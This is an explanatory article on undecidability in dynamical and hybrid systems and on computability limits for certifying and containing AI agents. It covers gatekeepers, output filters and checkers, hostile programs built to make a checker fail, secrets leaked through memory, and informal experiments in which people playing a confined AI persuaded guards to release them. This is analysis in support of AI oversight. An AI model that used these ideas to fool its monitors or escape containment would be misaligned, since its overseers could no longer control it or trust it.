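This is 0 exactly when x is one of the whole numbers from 0 to n, so a target with y = 0 forces x to be a whole number. With several copies of x and y, the target can also require a polynomial in the x's to be 0. Deciding whether the target can be reached is then Hilbert's tenth problem. Bell uses 17 dimensions for a version in which only the target varies.

### A program in the digits of two numbers

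A piecewise-linear map divides space into finitely many regions with straight borders and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each. *Undecidable problems* (2012) credits Cristopher Moore with the theorem that no algorithm can decide whether repeatedly applying such a map of the plane ever takes a given point to (0, 0).

As in Minsky's simulation, two numbers store the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, but here the symbols come after the decimal point. Suppose that the tape carries only 0s and 1s and that the machine's internal states have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The point (x, y) then represents the whole machine:

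- The whole-number part of x is the internal state.
- The decimals of x are the symbol under the head, followed by the symbols to its right.
- The decimals of y are the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest.

For example, x = 3.101 and y = 0.11 represent a machine in state 3 that is reading a 1. To the right of the head are 0 and 1, and to the left are two 1s. All other cells contain 0. Suppose the instruction for this situation is to write 0, move right and enter state 5. The new point is

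x' = 10(x − 3) − 1 + 5 = 5.01 and y' = (y + 0)/10 = 0.011.

The head now reads the 0 that was on its right, and the 0 it has just written is the first decimal of y'. To move left instead, the map moves the first decimal of y to the front of the decimals of x. Each formula depends only on the internal state and the first decimals of x and y, so finitely many rectangles are enough. When the machine halts, one more formula sends the point to (0, 0).

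When a system follows a single linear formula, it is easy to decide whether it reaches an exact point. Systems that apply different formulas in different regions of the plane can simulate any program, so the same question is undecidable for them. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) describes the one-dimensional case as a longstanding open problem, even for maps with only two pieces.

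### Continuous motion

Decidability also depends on dimension in systems that move continuously. In a piecewise-constant flow, each region has a fixed direction and speed, so a point moves in a straight line until it reaches a border. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proved in 1995 that whether one point ever reaches another is decidable in two dimensions and undecidable in three.

In the plane, a path can't cross itself. If it goes on forever, it must eventually cross the borders in a repeating order, as a spiral does. The crossing point changes by the same linear formula on each trip around, so an algorithm can calculate where the spiral leads. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under each other, and a flow can simulate a machine with two stacks. Tveretina and Funke (2011), in *Deciding Reachability for 3-Dimensional Multi-Linear Systems*, found conditions under which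 the three-dimensional problem is still decidable.

Hybrid automata combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. They have finitely many locations, each with its own rules for how real-valued variables change over time. A jump to another location may have a condition and may reset variables. For example, a thermostat has the locations "heating" and "off", and jumps to "off" when the temperature reaches 21 degrees and back to "heating" when it falls to 19. Timed automata are the special case in which every variable is a clock that runs at speed 1.

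Two large classes of hybrid automata have decidable reachability:

- In an initialised rectangular automaton, each variable's speed lies between two constants that depend on the location, and conditions compare variables only with constants. Whenever a jump changes a variable's range of speeds, it must also reset the variable. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that reachability is PSPACE-complete for this class.
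- In an o-minimal automaton, the motion within a location may follow complicated curves, but every jump must reset all the variables to values that don't depend on the old ones. The formulas may define only sets of numbers that consist of finitely many points and intervals, which excludes endless oscillation. Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry proved in 2000 that such a system has finitely many regions of states with the same future. An algorithm can compute these regions if, for example, polynomials with rational coefficients describe the motion and the jumps.

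The proof for the rectangular class translates the system into a timed automaton. If a variable runs at speed 3, dividing it by 3 turns it into a clock. If its speed can vary, two variables track its lowest and highest possible values.

This translation fails if even one variable can switch between two speeds without a reset. While a clock measures a time t, a variable at speed 2 rises by 2t. If the variable then switches to speed 1 and keeps its value, the system can use it to measure a time that depends on 2t. The system can double and halve times in this way, which lets it store a counter's value n as 1/2^n and simulate the warehouse agent. Reachability is therefore undecidable.

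The o-minimal class becomes undecidable if jumps are allowed to keep variables' old values. If a jump can apply a linear formula to two variables, the automaton can compute the piecewise-linear map that simulates a Turing machine.

### Does noise remove undecidability?

The simulation in the plane needs unlimited precision. The symbol 20 cells from the head is stored at about the 20th decimal place of x or y, and no physical quantity is that exact. Some researchers have therefore argued that undecidability is an artefact of the model and disappears when the model includes noise.

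*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) defines a system as robust if every target that is reachable at every noise level ε > 0 is also reachable without noise. In the ε-perturbed system, which has noise level ε, each step may lead to any point less than ε from the correct one.

Two systems on the number line illustrate the definition. Both start at 0, and harm occurs at 1. The first leaves the position x unchanged, and the second halves it at every step. Both are safe without noise. In the first, small errors can add up, so noise of any size can eventually push x to 1. In the second, halving shrinks old errors, so x always stays below 2ε and the system is safe whenever ε is less than 1/2.

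In 1999 Martin Fränzle gave a procedure for checking the safety of hybrid systems with a bounded state space and polynomial rules for motion and jumps. It gives the correct answer for every unsafe system and for every system that stays safe under some small amount of noise. It may run forever only on safe systems that become unsafe under arbitrarily small noise.

A simple method for a system with discrete steps runs two searches in parallel. One follows the system exactly to see whether it reaches the target. The other divides the space into small cells and builds a finite graph of every move the system could make with a little noise. If no path in the graph leads to the target, the target is unreachable. If a path does, the method tries smaller cells and less noise. For a robust system, one of the searches must succeed.

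Suppose that, for some polynomial q, noise of size 2^(−q(n)) never changes the answer for points whose descriptions have n bits. Blanc shows that reachability is then PSPACE-complete, under some further conditions on the map. Polynomial memory is enough because a cell of that size can be identified with polynomially many bits, so an algorithm can explore the graph of cells without storing the whole graph.

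One reply to the argument from noise is that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system is robust for a given target. A system fails to be robust only if the target is reachable under every noise level but unreachable without noise. An algorithm that detected such systems could answer "unreachable" for them and use the two searches for all others. It would then decide reachability for every system, which is impossible.

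Allowing for noise can replace one undecidable question with another. Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved in 2001 that, for several kinds of system, deciding whether a target is reachable at every noise level is Π1-complete. Without noise, reachability is Σ1-complete. For robust systems the two questions have the same answer, so reachability is decidable.

Third, a system can tolerate noise if it has unlimited space instead of unlimited precision. If whole numbers represent the tape, the system can correct any error smaller than 1/2 by rounding. *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations* (2021) shows that even smooth systems in one or two dimensions can simulate Turing machines robustly. This doesn't contradict the results for bounded spaces, because the numbers can become arbitrarily large.

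Real systems always have some noise, so an engineer may be happy to treat a safe but fragile system as unsafe. But some useful models are fragile because they are idealised. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings to the same height forever, but small pushes at the right moments can raise that height without limit.

### Answers within a tolerance

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke took this approach in 2012 with the idea of δ-decidability. Their algorithm takes a tolerance δ > 0 and a statement about real numbers in bounded ranges. The statement may include functions such as sine and the exponential, which can make exact truth undecidable. The algorithm returns either that the statement is false or that it is true when its inequalities are relaxed by δ. If the statement is false but its relaxed version is true, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either.

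For hybrid systems, the algorithm can check the statement that an unsafe state is reachable within a fixed time and number of jumps. If it answers "false", the system is safe within those limits. The other answer means only that a slightly altered system is unsafe. Suppose the water in a tank rises to 0.999 metres and the tank overflows above 1 metre. With δ = 0.01 the algorithm may raise a false alarm, but with δ = 0.0001 it must confirm that the tank is safe. If the water rises to exactly 1 metre, the tank is still safe, but the algorithm may raise a false alarm however small δ is.

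The algorithm is guaranteed to stop only because time and the number of jumps are limited. To prove safety for unlimited time, an engineer still has to find an inductive invariant, which the same algorithm can help check.

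## Certifying artificial agents: what the theorems do and do not show

An artificial agent that runs on a computer is a program, so a proof that the agent will stay safe is a proof about a program. Several papers argue from computability theory that nobody can give such proofs for advanced AI. They rely on the halting problem or on a generalisation of it that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

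### Rice's theorem

The function a program computes specifies which output, if any, the program returns for each input. Let P be a set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to P.

The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding whether a program's function is in P. Suppose that the function that never returns an output is outside P. (If it is in P, the same argument works for the functions outside P.) Let q be a program whose function is in P. For any program M and its input, we can build a new program that first runs M on that input and then, if M halts, runs q on its own input. The new program computes q's function if M halts, and otherwise never returns an output. An algorithm that decided membership in P would therefore decide halting.

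The theorem covers only properties that depend on the function alone:

| Property of a program | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| It returns an output for every input | Yes | No |
| Its text contains no instruction to open the safe | No, this concerns the text | Yes |
| It stops within 1,000 steps on input 0 | No, this concerns the number of steps | Yes |
| It never opens the safe while running | Not directly, this concerns the run | No |
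| It has an even number of lines and returns an output for every input | No, this partly concerns the text | No |

The fourth property needs its own proof because two programs can return the same outputs even if only one of them opens the safe while running. The construction with the forbidden loading dock provides that proof.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls a property semantic if all programs that compute the same function share it, and syntactic otherwise. The property in the last row of the table is syntactic, because adding an idle line to a program with an odd number of lines makes the number even without changing the function it computes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to syntactic properties, but Fox stresses that they may still be undecidable. Fox also proves that if we take the set of programs with a non-trivial semantic property and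 add finitely many other programs, membership in the set is still undecidable.

### The argument against containment

The best-known application to AI comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They model a superintelligent AI as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the result. Their argument has five steps:

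1. The AI can run any program on any input.
2. Harm is a definite event. The AI's programming language includes an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time.
3. Containing the AI requires a checker that always answers, correctly, whether R will cause harm when it receives D. A controller then blocks R if the answer is "yes" and lets it act if the answer is "no".
4. For any program T and input I, the AI could run T on I and then carry out the harmful operation. It would cause harm exactly when T halts on I.
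5. The checker would therefore decide the halting problem, so it can't exist.

The mathematics is sound, and the dispute is about the first three steps.

The second step makes the checker's task easier than it would be in reality, where people disagree about what counts as harm. The theorem shows that the question is undecidable even when harm is perfectly clearly defined. A vaguer definition would add another problem without removing this one.

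The first step is too weak to support the conclusion. Consider an interpreter that runs any program it receives but ignores every instruction to carry out the harmful operation. It can run all programs, but a short proof shows that it never carries out the operation, whatever its input. The argument works only if the AI lets the outcome of an arbitrary computation determine whether it does harm. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about the interpreter are undecidable, such as whether it ever finishes running a given program, but whether it carries out the harmful operation can be decided.

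A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. It also pointed out that an undecidability theorem about all programs doesn't stop engineers from verifying particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

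The second objection needs qualifying, because the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses only one program, which receives T and I as its input. No algorithm can tell which inputs make that program cause harm. Verifying a particular program therefore helps only if the verification covers all the inputs that matter, as the proof about the interpreter does.

CSER also claims that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Busy Beaver project gives some reason to doubt this. Antihydra, the best-known unsettled six-state machine, turned up in an enumeration, and nobody designed it to be difficult. CSER concedes that a program predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice.

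### Must the checker always answer?

The third step requires a checker that never answers "unknown" and a controller that allows every harmless program to act. The theorem doesn't rule out a controller that blocks everything it can't prove safe. Such a controller would also prevent harm, but it would block some harmless programs. A checker that is allowed to answer "unknown" need never be wrong, so Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that in the best case people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error doesn't follow.

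They also dismiss formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. But developers can choose to build a program whose structure makes a proof possible. The interpreter accepts unrestricted inputs and is still easy to verify.

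To show how hard checking can be, Alfonseca and colleagues point to the five-state Busy Beaver problem, which researchers have since solved.

### Where Rice's theorem was stretched too far

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may be unable to recognise a superintelligent machine when it arrives. They derive this from Rice's theorem, which they paraphrase as the claim that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. Fox objects that having a given number of states is a non-trivial property that is easy to check.

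A machine's intelligence may also depend on more than its outputs. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. It computes the same function as the fast version, but people would probably judge it less intelligent. If intelligence requires a certain speed, it is a syntactic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable.

Fox treats containment in the same way. A program might write a secret into its memory and erase it before returning a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, even though the program computes the same function as one that never wrote it down. Fox concludes that containment, defined strictly enough to exclude such leaks, may be decidable.

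That hope is weak, because the main argument of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't use Rice's theorem. We can build a program that runs M in a coded form and writes the secret into its memory only if M halts. So no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether they ever write the secret. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, but for a different reason. In informal experiments, people playing a confined AI persuaded their human guards to release them.

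Time limits don't guarantee decidability either. Suppose a program must answer every input of length n within 1,000 · n² steps. A program can spend part of this time running a machine M for n steps, then answer at once if M is still running and stall if M has halted. It meets the limit on every input exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the limit. The question becomes decidable if there are only finitely many inputs to check, or if the limit is the same number of steps for all inputs, because the program then has time to read only a limited part of any input.

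### Agents built from verified parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI model. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of verified parts, combined only in ways that preserve the desired property. This produces an infinite family of systems that all have the property by construction.

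An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains how this could work for neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. The proposal also assumes a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. One could check the network on all 2^L inputs of L bits, but this is infeasible for realistic input sizes.

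An easier approach is to filter the system's outputs. The judge checks each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. Every released output is therefore acceptable to the judge, whatever the network does. The filter works for any model that always halts, but replacing outputs may make the system less useful.

Loops can break this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker. It might never generate one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no such limit. If that loop never ends, the judge has no final output to assess, and approving each piece of text doesn't amount to approving the agent's behaviour over a whole run. Melo and colleagues therefore want the entire agent to have a step counter, or a design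 that is certain to reach a final state it can't leave.

They argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and returns an unacceptable output if M has halted by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but all its outputs are acceptable exactly when M never halts, which is undecidable in general. The networks in the proposal avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed length.

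Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system may be neither aligned nor practical to check. They suggest that a limit of around 2^80 steps is tractable, but a run that long would be far too long to follow. They also don't explain how to write the judge. Requiring it to predict all the consequences of an output would bring back the original problem.

### What finite evidence can confirm

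Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. Its rules concern only visible behaviour: performing a forbidden operation, publishing a value, or returning an answer. This restriction makes it possible to adapt Rice's theorem from functions to runs and show which rules are at least semi-decidable.

A finite record lists some visible events, in order, for finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if its behaviour on each of these inputs begins with the listed events. Pérez-Acle proves that a class of programs defined by visible behaviour is semi-decidable exactly when some program can generate a list of finite records such that the class consists of the programs that match at least one record on the list.

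If there is such a list, a gatekeeper can run a candidate on the inputs in each record and accept it when it matches one. For the converse, Pérez-Acle shows that a semi-decidable class can't fail in either of two ways:

- A member leaves the class by doing something more. If this were possible, we could build a program that behaves like the member while it secretly runs M, and does the extra thing if M halts. It would belong to the class exactly when M never halts.
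- A member belongs to the class only because of infinitely many events. We could then build a program that behaves like this member but falls silent if M halts. Again, it would belong exactly when M never halts.

In both cases, a program that confirmed every member of the class would also confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

| Rule | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can a program confirm every case of compliance? |
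|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request | No | No |
| Call the audit program on input 0 | No | Yes |

The secrecy rule compares two runs of a program, one for each value of a secret bit. If one run has published a value and the other hasn't, the second may just be slower. An apparent leak is therefore not proven until both runs have published values and those values differ.

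Any rule about visible behaviour that some programs obey and others violate is undecidable. A program that never does anything visible must either obey the rule or violate it. If it obeys, no checker can confirm every program that obeys, because a program that has been silent so far may still act. If it violates the rule, no checker can confirm every violation, for the same reason.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write such rules to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Compliance is then semi-decidable, and later behaviour can't undo it. But these rules may not provide the protection people want, because a program that calls the audit program on input 0 can still perform the forbidden operation afterwards.

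### Lists of programs to admit

Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a gatekeeper must admit from the larger class it may admit. The gatekeeper needs only a set that contains every program it must admit and none outside the larger class, so it doesn't have to classify every program. If such a set is decidable, the gatekeeper can answer correctly every time. If the set is only semi-decidable, the gatekeeper can still admit every program it must, but it may never reach a decision on others.

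For example, suppose a certifier must admit all two-line programs that load a number and return it. These programs are easy to recognise from their text, and all of them obey the rules on safety, secrecy and answering requests. The certifier can meet its requirement by admitting exactly these programs, even though none of the three rules is decidable.

If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, the list has to contain exactly the safe programs, and the original impossibility result applies again. The guarantees people can get therefore depend on how many safe programs they are willing to reject.

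Some software already makes this trade-off. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with a proof of safety, so the system receiving it only has to check the proof.

Such a gatekeeper always rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. Like the machine that halts if it finds a proof that it never halts, the program performs the forbidden operation if it finds a certificate of its own safety. By the same argument, the program is safe, but a gatekeeper that is never wrong can't certify it. The program is not much longer than the gatekeeper's checking program. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

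A very simple list of approved programs can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined all small finite systems of a certain type and listed only those whose descriptions contained no forbidden operation. The list included 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more sophisticated checker would do better, since safety is decidable for these finite systems.

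### Random programs and hostile programs

The theorems concern the worst case. To find out how often a simple test fails on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved those that had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. An eight-step test caught all the unsafe programs with four instructions, but the share it missed rose steadily with length, to 30.2 per cent at 24 instructions. Longer tests did much better:

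| Length of the test | Share of unsafe 24-instruction programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | None |

A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample. Few programs are unsafe to begin with, so even among the 24-instruction programs that the eight-step test approves, only about one in 200 is unsafe.

These figures may be too favourable. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true behaviour the available methods couldn't establish, and very late violations would be most likely among those. The programs are also random strings of instructions, unlike an AI system's code, so the 1.6 per cent doesn't estimate how often such a system would write unsafe code.

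Longer tests didn't remove all the errors for secrecy. Tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on their length. The longest tests made this mistake only with programs that publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other whenever the test stops.

Hostile programs give a very different result. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against its own version of d_T, the program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts. The checker that ran the hostile program for the whole time was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every limit. A low failure rate on random programs therefore offers little reassurance if a program's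 author knows the checker and wants it to fail.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent may change its own program after somebody has verified it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers agents that are general in a strong sense: they can carry out any computation and modify themselves without restriction. An update rule is a program that turns the text of any agent into the text of its next version. The main theorem about self-modification has three conditions:

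- What the next version computes depends only on what the old version computes.
- A program that never returns an output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because preserving that status is a non-trivial property of the function a program computes. As stated, the theorem excludes pure prohibitions, which a silent program satisfies. The same proof works for them if the silent program's updated version is also safe.

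Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, because the undecidability may come entirely from the question of whether the current version is safe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update removes all answers except the one to input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" predicts this correctly.

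The paper's further conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, is false. Suppose again that a program is safe if it answers every input, and that each update adds 1 to every answer, except that if a program's answer to input 0 is 0 or missing, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets all three conditions. A program that answers 1 to every input becomes one that answers 2 to every input, then 3, and so on forever, and every version is provably safe.

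The theorem shows that no general method can approve or reject every update made under an unrestricted rule. Developers can instead allow a change only if it comes with a proof that the next version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the updates can avoid the theorem, but points out that the agent must then give up some safe improvements.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a more capable AI supervised another, it would have to be general too, so somebody would need to verify the supervisor, and so on without end. This argument doesn't apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs, because a small, fixed program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one may require great ability.

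Gumbau Mezquita also rejects Melo and colleagues' proposal to use only finite systems that always halt. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no program can confirm every true statement of the form "this holds in all finite systems". No general method can therefore certify safety for all sizes of hardware at once. A developer who wants a guarantee for one machine doesn't need such a certificate, although checking even that machine can take far too long.

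### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, ask whether an AI system can itself be a reliable checker. They give three terms strict meanings:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

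They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and at human level at the same time. The proof uses the task of recognising programs that stop on every input. For an AI system A, it constructs a program G that receives a program p and a proposed record r of A's reasoning about p. G then does the following:

1. Check whether r is a genuine record of A examining p and concluding that p always stops. If it isn't, stop.
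2. If it is, run p on the input (p, r) and return a different output from p's.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs p only if A has concluded that p always stops. But A can never conclude that G always stops. If it did, and r were the record of its reasoning, G's output on the input (G, r) would have to differ from itself.

People who trust A can therefore prove that G always stops, but A can only return "don't know". Training a new version of A to recognise G still leaves other cases it can't decide, just as adding special cases one at a time never completes a halting tester.

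The people have an advantage because they assume that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that G always stops if A is accurate, and a system that could state conditional results might prove this too. A second AI system that trusted A could also solve the problem, so the theorem doesn't separate humans from machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they didn't aim to show such a separation, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorems show human minds can do more than any machine.

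Panigrahy and Sharan's standard of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than the usual one. It allows no exceptions, so a system that solved every other problem people care about would still fail because of G. They acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

A similar result holds for harm. If A always stops and never enters a harmful state itself, there is a harmless program that people who trust A can certify as harmless but A can't. Adding a time limit doesn't avoid the problem. As with Pérez-Acle's checkers, A needs almost the whole limit to judge some programs, even though people who trust A have a short proof that these programs don't halt in time.

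Letting A give probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't help. If A always stops and its stated probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.25, then some program halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always answers "don't know" about it.
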